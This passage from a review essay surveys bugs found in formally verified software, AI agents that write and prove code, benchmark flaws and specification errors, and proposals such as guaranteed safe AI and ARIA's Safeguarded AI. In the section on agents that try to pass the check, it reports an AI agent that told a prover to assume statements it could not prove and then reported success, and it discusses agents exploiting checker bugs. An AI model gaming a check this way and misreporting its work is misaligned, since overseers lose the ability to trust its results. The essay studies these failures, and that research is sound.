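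The developers had assumed that a report of success meant a proof existed. Of the three tool bugs, one was in the package and one was in the build tool. In the third, a user who interrupted the verifier got a report that the files had passed. The two bugs that produced false reports of success were outside the core that does the logical reasoning.

### Known bugs in unproved systems

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of confirmed bug reports from four unproved systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing the totals for proved and unproved systems, because the unproved ones have far more features and users, and the two sets of bugs were found in different ways. Still, eight months of searching found no protocol bugs in the proved systems, which is good evidence that the proofs worked where they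 applied.

The same data suggest that proving the protocol alone would have prevented only about 2% of the reported bugs. Far more were in each machine's storage (230) and in management tools (160). But protocol bugs may do more damage than most, since they can leave copies of the data in conflict.

More recent tests are consistent with the finding about protocols. Lim, a writer at Antithesis, which sells a testing platform, reported in 2026 that the company had found bugs in every implementation of Raft it had tested. Raft's design has a machine-checked proof, but that proof doesn't cover these implementations. One widely used implementation, HashiCorp Raft, handled some incoming messages separately to save time, although the design requires a server to handle one event at a time. As a result, two servers could carry out different commands at the same point in the sequence. A proof of the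 code, like Verdi's, would have had to account for this shortcut.

### Testing the specification

Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The tools test the joining code by duplicating and reordering messages, interrupting writes to disk and producing false system errors. They test the proof tools by submitting programs that should fail verification. The researchers also recommend designing verifiers to treat anything unexpected as a failure, and extending proofs to the code that handles communication. The extended proofs would have prevented about half of the bugs in the joining code.

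Their tool tests a specification by disabling random pieces of the code and running the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may not require whatever the missing piece did. The tool took between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average, depending on the function, to rediscover IronFleet's gap. The method works only if the program does more than its specification demands. If IronFleet's programmers had never thought of repeated requests, the code would have had no check for the tool to disable, and the tool would have missed the gap.

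Another method would help in that case. Somebody who did not write the specification states a consequence that should follow from it, such as "one request to add one raises the counter by one", and tries to prove it. An attempt to prove this from IronFleet's specification would have failed.

AI agents can do some of this work. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) assembled programming tasks with formal specifications that people had reviewed, and let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy. These proofs exposed several errors that the reviewers had missed. But IronFleet's specification would have passed such a test, because it required too little.

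### Random tests of C compilers

A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, and most proofs about source code assume the compiler is correct. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, a tool that generates random, valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers.

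One of the 11 was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that the instructions it produces behave as the C program should. Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made it silently produce wrong code, all in the unproved first stage that interprets the C text. In one case, a program tested whether −1 was at most a number that could only be 0 or 1, and the compiled version evaluated the test as false.

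Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction stores that number in 16 bits, which can't hold anything below −32,768. The description left out this limit because CompCert's developers expected the next tool in the chain to catch such numbers, and it did.

Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's proved middle stages after about six years of computing time, though they found bugs in those stages of every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to more of the first stage.

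CompCert's later bugs follow the same pattern. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists one bug in the code that prints instructions and two in descriptions of instructions, which omitted the fact that the instructions overwrite temporary data. CompCert is now part of a control platform for nuclear plants. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) cites random testing in which CompCert's bug rate was orders of magnitude below that of ordinary compilers.

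### Nine years of proved cryptography

HACL\*, a proved library of encryption routines used in Firefox and Linux, has a longer record in everyday use. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), by one of HACL\*'s creators, reports that the team found bugs in the library's specifications twice in nine years. Users more often found bugs in the unproved C code that adapts the library to different machines. That code has only 1,800 lines, compared with about 135,000 generated from proved code.

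Bhargavan also wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in the proved code of libcrux, a newer library. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) disputes this. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine are in unproved code and four are in the formal specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant. Part of the dispute may be about whether a specification counts as "verified code", but a wrong constant in a specification can mislead users either way.

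### Software that AI agents wrote and proved

Audits of AI-proved software are recent, and there are few of them. The best known covers lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib. According to Lean (2026), the project behind the language and proof checker of that name, a general-purpose AI converted zlib to Lean, passed its test suite and proved the result correct. The main theorem is, in essence:

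decompress(compress(*d*)) = *d*, for all data *d* up to a size limit.

This theorem would also hold for a program that returned its input unchanged, although lean-zip's test suite and other proofs cover more than that. The theorem doesn't cover damaged or malicious files, because it applies only to data that lean-zip itself compressed.

Kiran Gopinathan had an AI agent attack lean-zip in April 2026 and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not treat the code as perfect and stop looking for bugs. In 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's proved code, but it found two bugs outside that code.

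One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which nobody had proved correct. The code didn't check the content size listed in a file, so a tiny file with an enormous listed size made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other was in the runtime, the code that every Lean program needs in order to run. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes of memory. This sum wraps round to zero at 2⁶⁴, so for the largest possible *n* it gives

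(24 + 2⁶⁴ − 1) mod 2⁶⁴ = 23.

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and could then write far more. Every proof about a Lean program assumes that the runtime is correct, so the proofs could not have revealed this error.

Specifications caused more of the problems in a larger collection of software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved in Ada/SPARK, a language for high-integrity systems. The prover confirmed 49,280 statements about the code, but for most modules these showed only that the program would not fail with errors such as overflow, not that it computed the right answer.

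One module implemented SSH, a standard for secure connections. SSH makes encryption keys by combining several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. The proof succeeded because no formal statement specified the order. When the program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the connection seemed to open normally, but the first encrypted message failed. If the agent had tested its program only against a copy of itself, both sides would have used the same wrong order and the test would have passed.

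In another module, an encryption routine packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest version of the scheme. Published test values for the larger versions exposed the error.

The proofs caught real errors too. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), an AI agent could not finish a proof about a routine that produces output in several pieces, because the routine sometimes wrote a new piece over the previous one. The error never occurred when a program requested all the output at once, so simple tests could easily have missed it. The agent drafted a bug report and suggested a one-line fix.

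### Agents that try to pass the check

An AI agent that has to get a program through a prover can also cheat. In Philipp's SSH project and its companions, a human reviewer noticed that an agent that could not prove some statements had told the prover to assume them, then reported success.

In a second project, described in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had agents write and prove programs that check the answers of solvers such as Z3. The proof of one checker covered its reasoning but not the step that reported the verdict. In a test, a version with the two verdicts deliberately swapped still passed the proof and printed "verified" for every answer it had rejected. Philipp extended the proof to cover the choice of verdict, but the few lines that print it remain unproved.

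Bugs in proof checkers matter more when whoever writes the proof might cheat. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) report in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that Coq, the proof checker used for CompCert, has had about one critical bug a year. They think it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers could have exploited one by accident without inspection or testing catching it. This assumes that nobody is trying to get a false proof accepted, but an AI agent rewarded for getting its proofs accepted might try.

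In July 2026 the Lean project fixed two bugs in its kernel, the small program that checks every Lean proof. Lean's release notes (2026) credit GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to find the first. An AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, revealed the second, according to the official account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Unlike the tool bugs of 2017, both were in the core of the checker. A separately written checker did not have the second bug. Running several checkers therefore makes cheating harder, but the Lean project warns that a single proof could still exploit this bug and an unrelated one in the other checker.

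### False assumptions and wrong wishes

Most of the bugs in these studies arose where proved code met other software. Of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found, 11 were in the code joining the two. Nine of Kobeissi's 13 were in unproved code, and both of lean-zip's were in its archive reader and runtime. Far fewer bugs came from mistakes about what users wanted. Even the specification errors in the SSH and encryption modules arose because the agent failed to carry over the right answer from a published standard, not because it was mistaken about what users wanted.

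This complicates the idea that once AI proves its code, the only errors left will be in what people asked for. A false assumption about the network is an error in stated intent under the first section's definitions, because *W* is false. But the joining code is also a program. Verdi's joining code let a client insert extra commands by putting line breaks in a request, which a programmer would call an ordinary coding fault. If an AI also had to prove the joining code, many of these bugs would be found. The proof would then rest on assumptions about the operating system and the network. Engineers can at least look up and test those assumptions, but testing the network could not have settled whether IronFleet's users were entitled to "exactly once".

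Wrong requirements may be more common in other kinds of software. People have agreed for decades on what a compiler or a compression program should do, and often have a written standard for it. The researchers also searched mainly for crashes, wrong results and departures from documented behaviour, and a wrong requirement may cause none of these.

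## AI-written code: errors in the request, the specification and the program

People who ask an AI for new software seldom have a written standard to point to, and their requests leave a lot out. In *SWE-Clar* (October 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues measured how much these omissions matter. They adapted 100 programming jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000, and gave AI agents the client's incomplete request. Before writing any software, an agent could question a simulated client, a second AI that had the full requirements. The agent then worked alone and passed a task only if its software passed every acceptance test.

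GPT-6 Astra did best, with 67 of the 100 tasks, ahead of Claude Opus 5 (63) and Claude Fable 5.1 (60). Li and colleagues also ran two weaker models without any questions, and again with complete requirements from the start.

| What the agent had | Tasks passed, GPT-5.6 Luna | Tasks passed, GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request | 6 | 5 |
| The request and the client's answers | 49 | 39 |
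| Complete requirements | 75 | 71 |

GPT-5.6 Luna failed 51 tasks after questioning the client but only 25 with complete requirements, so gaps in what it knew about the requirements account for roughly 26 of the 51 failures. For GLM-5.3 Flash, they account for about 32 of 61. That is just over half for each model, and the remaining failures happened even with complete requirements. Unlike accident investigators, Li and colleagues did not have to judge the cause of each failure, because they kept the tasks the same and changed only the information the agent had.

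The estimate could be too high, because the acceptance tests depend on exact details such as how to start the program and how to format its output. An agent that guessed a different but sensible format would fail the tests, though a real client might not mind. The estimate could also be too low, because the simulated client had exact requirements from the start, while real clients may be wrong about what they need or work it out as they go. In the original Upwork conversations where new requirements came up after the first request, an average of 31% of those requirements appeared after the first quarter of the conversation.

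In a separate run, Li and colleagues questioned each agent about the 512 requirements. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement that was missing from the request, agents got it wrong in 2.8% to 6.4% of cases, depending on the model. For another 6.1% to 7.8% of all the requirements, the agent explained the requirement correctly but its software failed the test. These failures are the clearest coding faults in the study, and trying to prove the code against a correct specification would probably have exposed most of them. A proof would not expose the misunderstandings if the same agent wrote both the code and the specification.

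### What agents do when something is missing

In *AM-Bench*, also from October, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions or producing a report from an access log, and made one kind of information at a time ambiguous or missing. They tested two DeepSeek V4 models, two GPT-5.6 models and GLM-5.3, each in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work). For every run, they checked whether the agent had finished the task and whether it had obeyed the task's constraints, such as a ban on opening certain files.

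| Request | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal usually left the work visibly unfinished. When the constraints were missing, agents finished as many tasks as before, but every finished task broke a constraint. A user who looked only at the result would have seen nothing wrong. The 100% violation rate is partly a product of the design, since Huang and colleagues included tools that break the constraints and then graded agents on rules the agents had never received. So it doesn't measure how often agents do forbidden things in ordinary use. But the problem resembles the one on Mars Polar Lander, where no software requirement prohibited shutting the engines down in the air.

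Agents seldom asked about the gaps. When the request was incomplete or ambiguous, they asked in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked had received the complete information, the share of fully successful runs would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. An agent has an obvious reason to ask about a missing goal, but nothing in the request prompts it to ask about a constraint that nobody mentioned.

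Earlier models had the same difficulty. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, published by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues in April 2026, tested four models on 300 tasks with three to five gaps in each. Agents typically came across a gap only after starting work, and could then question a simulated person. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 69.1% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but only 9.4% when it had to ask for what was missing, and the other models did no better. On database queries, its success rate fell from 90.7% to 39.3%.

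Simple arithmetic explains much of the drop. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps. If a task has four gaps and the agent finds each one independently, it finds all four with probability

0.61⁴ ≈ 0.14,

and does so at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − 0.86³ ≈ 0.36, close to the measured 39.3%. An agent can therefore notice most of the omissions and still fail most of the tasks. The tasks were harsher than ordinary work, though, because Trinh and colleagues kept only gaps that an agent could not fill by searching or guessing.

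People soon tire of needless questions, so having a model ask about everything is not a solution. *CONTRA* (October 2026) reports that models that choose their own questions often miss necessary ones, while an older method that compares several draft programs asks many unnecessary ones. The paper's own method generates programs under different answers to a possible question, and asks the question only if those programs behave differently. With agents built on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models, it struck a better balance between missed and unnecessary questions than the rival methods. Training also helps. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking well, it asked better questions and completed more tasks.

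### Failed runs sorted by stage

In *SWE-RPG* (August 2026), Zhou, Chong and colleagues tried to find the stage at which each failed run went wrong. For 163 bug fixes and new features from open-source projects, they wrote down the requirements that the original request had left implicit. In one request, a user complained that a program stripped spaces when importing tab-separated files. The unstated requirement was that the import of comma-separated files should not change.

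They ran three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) with six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3. The agents resolved 31.5% of tasks on average, and the best combination, OpenCode with Kimi K3, resolved 49.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol then read the record of each failed run and assigned the failure to the earliest stage that went wrong.

Requirements or planning came first in 46.7% of all runs. Planning alone accounted for between 5.5% and 17.8%, depending on the combination, so the average for requirements is between 28.9% and 41.2% of runs. Since 68.5% of runs failed, requirements account for between 42% and 60% of the failures. The figure from the Upwork tasks, just over half, is within that range.

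This agreement is encouraging, but Zhou and colleagues' method favours attributing failures to requirements errors. If an agent misread a requirement and also made a coding mistake, they counted only the misreading, although Johnson and Holloway had warned against treating whatever came first as the cause. Zhou and colleagues also worked out the implicit requirements with hindsight, partly from the developers' finished fixes. About a tenth of these "requirements" concerned code structure and naming, which matter to programmers but aren't statements of what must be true in the world. However, people who checked 50 of GPT-5.6 Sol's classifications agreed with 46. None of the accident collections reports a comparable check.

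### Coding tests that ask for the wrong thing

A model can also fail a coding test because the test is wrong. The tasks in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, come from problem reports on open-source projects. A model receives the report and the existing code, then writes a fix that must pass tests the model can't see. The tests are in effect a specification, and reviewers have repeatedly found that they don't match the written request.

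The latest audit, from July 2026, covers SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and experienced engineers identified 249 (34.1%). Some tests required details that the request never mentioned, and others were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose request called for one space while the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

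OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro only in February, when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had already checked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined the 138 tasks that the model o3 did not reliably solve and found that at least 59.4% of them were flawed.

| Flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
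|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular way of writing the fix | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check behaviour missing from the request | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

One test used a function called `get_annotation`, but that name was not in the request, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail. Another task described only one of three problems that the original programmers had fixed together, but its tests covered all three.

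OpenAI's second reason for dropping the benchmark was that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the request did not clearly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it had learned of the option from a later release of the software. A model can therefore appear to understand an unstated requirement when it has only memorised the answer.

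The 82 flawed tasks make up at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified, although three developers had independently reviewed each task before OpenAI included it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the share of invalid tasks at roughly 5% to 10%. The figure depends partly on how much a programmer should be expected to infer from a project's conventions.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes that first review, in which 93 developers examined 1,699 of the original tasks. They marked 38.3% as having unclear requests and 61.1% as having tests that might reject a valid fix. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks in all. To be cautious, it counted a task as marked if even one of its three reviewers objected.

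At least 38.3 + 61.1 − 68.3 = 31.1% of the tasks had both flaws, because the tasks with either flaw can't exceed the 68.3% that OpenAI discarded. That is about four fifths of the tasks with unclear requests. The overlap makes sense because when the tests check something that the request left out, a reviewer can fairly object to the request or the tests. *Asking What Matters* (2026) used the developers' notes on 112 unclear requests to identify six kinds of missing information, the most common of which affected 65% of the requests. Typical omissions were error messages and a description of the correct output.

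All of these tasks began as notes between people who could talk to each other, so they may be less clear than requests written for an AI. The audits show that coding scores can count errors in the request as errors in the code, but the audits don't measure how often real users make errors in their requests.

### Scoring specifications, code and proofs separately

If an AI writes both a program and its specification, a proof shows only that the two agree. The AI could copy the program's logic, including its mistakes, into the specification, and the proof would be trivial. Researchers therefore score each part separately against a reference that people have checked.

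*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) scores AI-written code, specifications and proofs on 189 small tasks in Lean. It runs tests on the code and checks the proof with Lean's own checker. For a specification, it first tries to prove that the specification agrees with a reference. If that fails, it compares the two on test cases, typically five correct input–output pairs and twelve incorrect ones. CLEVER, a set of 161 tasks, also compares each specification with a reference hidden from the model. Separately, it asks models to write code for a specification that people supply and prove that the code meets it.

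| Benchmark and part | Result | Model and date |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA, code | 72.6% correct | o3, May 2025 |
| VERINA, specification | 52.3% correct | o3, May 2025 |
| VERINA, proof at the first attempt | 4.9% | o3, May 2025 |
| VERINA, specification passes the type check | 85.2% to 95.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol, October 2026 |
| VERINA, specification passes all finite tests | At least 50% in the best set-up | GPT-5.6 Sol, October 2026 |
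| CLEVER, specification passes the type check | 68.9% to 90.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol, October 2026 |

In the 2025 results, o3 got the specification wrong in 47.7% of tasks and the code wrong in 27.4%. Specifications were judged slightly more strictly, because a program only had to pass a handful of tests, whereas a specification also had to reject wrong answers. The proof score is badly out of date, as the AI-written proofs of lean-zip show.

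The October 2026 results come from *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote specifications in four set-ups. A type check establishes that the parts of a statement fit together, for instance that it compares a number with another number and not with a list. If the user wants a program that takes a whole number *x* and returns a larger one, *y*, the right condition is *y* > *x*. But *y* < *x* also passes the type check, and so does the constant "true", which every program satisfies. A model could therefore pass the check every time by answering "true".

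Nair and colleagues had much more trouble measuring whether the specifications were right. They looked for proofs that each one was equivalent to its reference specification, and found at most four for the 189 VERINA tasks in any set-up and none for CLEVER. But failing to find a proof is weak evidence that a specification is wrong. For adding two integers, GPT-5.6 Sol's specification required the result to equal *x* + *y*, while the reference required the result minus *x* minus *y* to be zero. The two are equivalent, but they found no proof.

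Tests were not decisive either. In the best set-up, 95 of the 189 VERINA specifications passed every test. Those that did not pass are not necessarily wrong, because across all four set-ups, 357 of the 469 such specifications had run into errors in the testing software. The study therefore does not establish how many specifications captured what the user wanted.

The reference specification can be wrong too. One CLEVER task asks for the area of a triangle with base *a* and height *h*. GPT-5.6 Sol's specification required the result to be *ah*/2 whenever neither number is negative. A misplaced condition makes the reference constrain the result only when *a* = 0, so it would accept an area of 999 for a base of 2 and a height of 3. A grader who trusted the reference would reject the model's better specification because the two don't match.

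### The "common elements" specification

Experts can miss such gaps when they read a specification that looks sensible. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists *a* and *b* have in common. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". In ordinary notation, it has two conditions:

for every *x*: *x* ∈ result ⇒ (*x* ∈ *a* and *x* ∈ *b*)

no element appears twice in the result.

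Everything in the result must therefore be in both lists. But nothing requires an element that is in both lists to be in the result, so a program that always returns the empty list satisfies both conditions. The repair changes one symbol, turning "only if" into "if and only if":

for every *x*: *x* ∈ result ⇔ (*x* ∈ *a* and *x* ∈ *b*).

An automated check found the gap, using two properties that a good specification should have. A specification is *sound* if it accepts every correct output, and *complete* if it rejects every incorrect one. (Ye and colleagues swap the two terms.) The specification above is sound but incomplete. Incompleteness is the more dangerous flaw for a proof, because a wrong program can then be proved to meet the specification.

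Both properties can be estimated from test cases before anybody writes the program. Write *S*(*i*, *o*) if the specification accepts output *o* for input *i*. The specification is sound on a set of tests if *S*(*i*, *o*) holds for every test. To estimate completeness, one alters each correct output *o* to get wrong outputs *o*′ and calculates

completeness ≈ (number of altered outputs that *S* rejects) / (number of altered outputs tried).

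Take the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, whose common elements are 2 and 3, and try four altered outputs.

| Output | Correct? | Original specification | Repaired specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| Empty list | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2 | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2, 3, 4 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | No | Rejects | Rejects |

Both versions are sound on this test. The original rejects two of the four wrong outputs, for an estimated completeness of 50%, and the repaired version rejects all four. The estimate depends on the choice of alterations. With only the last two, the original would also have scored 100%. Lahiri therefore wants alterations that resemble the mistakes people and AI systems make.

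Across the full set of specifications, the automated check found three that the experts had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copy-and-paste errors. Incomplete specifications can still be useful. Lahiri reports that conditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in a large collection from Java projects.

Nair and colleagues show that a specification can score perfectly on both measures and still be useless. They hand-wrote several specifications for a program that returns a number *y* larger than *x*. Each has a precondition, which states the inputs the program must handle, and a condition on the output. They used −1, 0 and 1 as test inputs.

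| Precondition | Condition on the output | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *y* > *x* | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| None | *y* ≥ *x* | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| None | *y* = *x* + 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| *x* > 0 | *y* > *x* | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Never true | *y* > *x* | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The second specification would let a program return *x* itself. The third rejects some correct answers, but any program that meets it still does what the user asked. The last is the most misleading, because its condition on the output is exactly right but its precondition excludes every input. Every program satisfies it, so a proof would always succeed. Nair and colleagues did not measure how often models write specifications like this.

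### Asking people about examples

The tests in these estimates need correct outputs, and sometimes only the user knows what those are. Both versions of the "common elements" specification accept 3, 2 as well as 2, 3. Whether the order matters depends on what the user wants, which no automated check can determine.

TiCoder, a research tool that Lahiri describes, puts such questions to the user as examples. It has a language model write several candidate programs and tests for a request, then looks for inputs for which the programs give different outputs. If the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, one question is whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The user can answer yes, no or undefined. A "no" means the result should not contain repeats, so TiCoder discards the candidates that keep them. The user never has to read a formal specification, and the approved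 examples can serve as tests for later versions.

In a controlled study, 15 professional developers judged whether AI-written code was correct. They were right 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% of the time without it, a statistically significant difference (*p* < 0.001). They also found the work less mentally demanding with TiCoder.

However, the study had only fifteen developers, working on benchmark problems that are much smaller and clearer than most real software. It measured whether they could recognise correct code, not whether they ended up with software that served its purpose. Even with TiCoder, they misjudged about one program in six.

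The method also depends on the candidate programs behaving differently. If they all rest on the same false assumption, nothing prompts TiCoder to ask the developer about it. If a model had written ten versions of Mars Polar Lander's touchdown software, all of them might have assumed that the leg sensors were reliable. Even if TiCoder had asked whether an early touchdown signal should stop the engines, the developer would have needed to understand why the question mattered.

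## Proposals that people specify and AI implements and proves

With TiCoder, people approve examples. Several researchers go further and propose that people state what software must do and leave both the code and its proof to AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, calls this "vericoding" in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. Advocates generally accept that specifications can still be wrong but disagree about how much this matters.

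### What the proposals leave to people

The case for these proposals is largely about cost. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C code. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines for every line of code. For most software, the bugs cost less than such a proof would. AI could make proofs cheap, and its mistakes in a proof do little harm, because a proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI tries again. Kleppmann expects people to then stop reading AI-written code, just as they don't read the machine code compilers produce.

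Kleppmann leaves the specification to people and expects writing it to become the difficult part. AI could help by translating between formal and ordinary language. The translation might lose subtleties, a risk Kleppmann calls manageable. His post gives no evidence of how often this happens, and the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol's specifications did not establish it either.

Leonardo de Moura, who designed Lean, also expects specification to become the core of engineering. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) suggests the shortcut of using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For sorting, this could be a program that tries every ordering of the list until it finds one in ascending order. Twenty numbers have more than two billion billion orderings, so the program is too slow to use in practice, but it is easy to understand. The AI writes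 a fast version and proves that the two always give the same answer.

This shortcut would have prevented the empty-list mistake, because every ordering of a list contains all its elements. People can also run the slow program on small inputs and look at the results, which they can't do with most formulas. But the shortcut doesn't help with false domain assumptions. Even the simplest program for reverse thrust would rely on pulses from the wheels.

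De Moura argues that attempting a proof exposes wrong assumptions, because some step then can't be proved. For example, researchers using Veil, a verification tool built on Lean, found an inconsistency that two other tools had missed in an earlier formal verification of the Rabia protocol. De Moura also asks who should decide what "correct" means for a medical device or a voting system. A public formal specification lets outsiders see what somebody decided, but it doesn't settle who should decide.

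De Moura claims in the essay that components fit together safely if each is proved against a shared specification, but this is true only if the specification includes the rules for the whole system. A commenter on the forum Lobsters objected that correct components can together break such a rule. Suppose two pumps feed a pipe that can carry 15 litres a second, and each pump's program is proved never to deliver more than 10. Both proofs are valid, but the pipe can still burst if the shared specification doesn't include its limit.

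Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, proposes that people judge the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, and says AI can do everything that follows from a faithful specification. Lahiri proposes less formality for ordinary software, where a user might approve a few tests that settle the most likely misunderstandings. Only critical software would need a full formal specification and a proof. In some narrow fields, a special-purpose language can make the specification complete enough for a tool to generate the code from it. 3DGen, for example, used AI agents to turn published descriptions of network formats into such specifications, and produced verified programs for reading 20 of the formats.

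3DGen worked from written standards. Lahiri writes that for new software, only the user can say whether a specification is right, and calls checking specifications the central bottleneck.

*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) leaves people with much less to do, because AI writes the specifications too. When applied to three existing programs, the system produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. This is a good way to find bugs, since a failed proof prompts somebody to look at the code. But the number of theorems is a poor measure of how much they establish, because a theorem can follow from a definition, whatever the program does. Another Lobsters commenter had seen people define "valid" as "P or Q" and then prove that if neither P nor Q holds, the result is not valid.

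### Guaranteed safe AI and the British programme

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to software and to AI systems that act in the world, such as self-driving cars. In its approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

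The world model corresponds to *W*, the domain assumptions. The safety specification is closer to the requirement *R* than to *S*, because it concerns effects in the world. If *P* stands for the behaviour of the system, the verifier has to establish that

*W* ∧ *P* ⇒ *R*.

This is more ambitious than proving that code meets a specification. In the reverse-thrust example, the proof would depend openly on the assumption that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway. The assumption could still be false, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for that risk. If the world model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a system with a proof that covers *n* steps should be safe in reality with probability at least

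(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

With one step a second and an *ε* of one in a million, the bound is about 92% for a day but only 7% for a month. The real probability could be much higher, because an error in the model need not cause harm. Still, because the bound falls over time, a guarantee for a short period is easier to defend than a permanent one.

Dalrymple and colleagues worry more about wrong specifications than Kleppmann does. They think it is hard to specify a complex task without a substantial gap between what people write and what they mean. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a good measure stops being good once it becomes a target. The program that returned an empty list is a small example. Nobody trying to sort a list would write it, but an AI searching for any program that provably meets the specification might find it first. A gap in the specification that did no harm while people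 wrote the code could therefore become dangerous when AI writes it.

They rank specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (everything people might want in every situation). Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3. They suggest starting with narrow cases, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. People would decide together how much risk to accept, and outsiders could inspect the specification and the world model. AI could help by finding cases where two candidate specifications differ.

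A British government agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is funding similar work. Its *Safeguarded AI* programme has £59 million, according to the programme's page. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could safely run physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

Both aims have changed. Dalrymple, then the director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme had dropped its plan to fund specialised AI models because general ones were acquiring the necessary abilities anyway. *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026 by the new director, Ammann, moves the £18 million set aside for those models into tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely.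 ARIA cancelled the next phase of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, inviting some teams to build and verify critical components and others to attack them. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Cybersecurity is probably where proofs of code can prevent the most failures, since memory errors made up most of the serious flaws in Chrome. As a precedent, Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which seL4 and other proved components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. But the move to cybersecurity takes ARIA away, for now, from the physical systems where false domain assumptions have done so much damage.

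Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. The programme therefore also funds work that aims to help people state their goals and to show them edge cases and hidden assumptions, though this work has not yet produced results.

### How many failures would remain

Suppose coding faults cause a share *c* of failures, and proofs remove a fraction *e* of those. The share of the original failures that remains is

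1 − *ce*.

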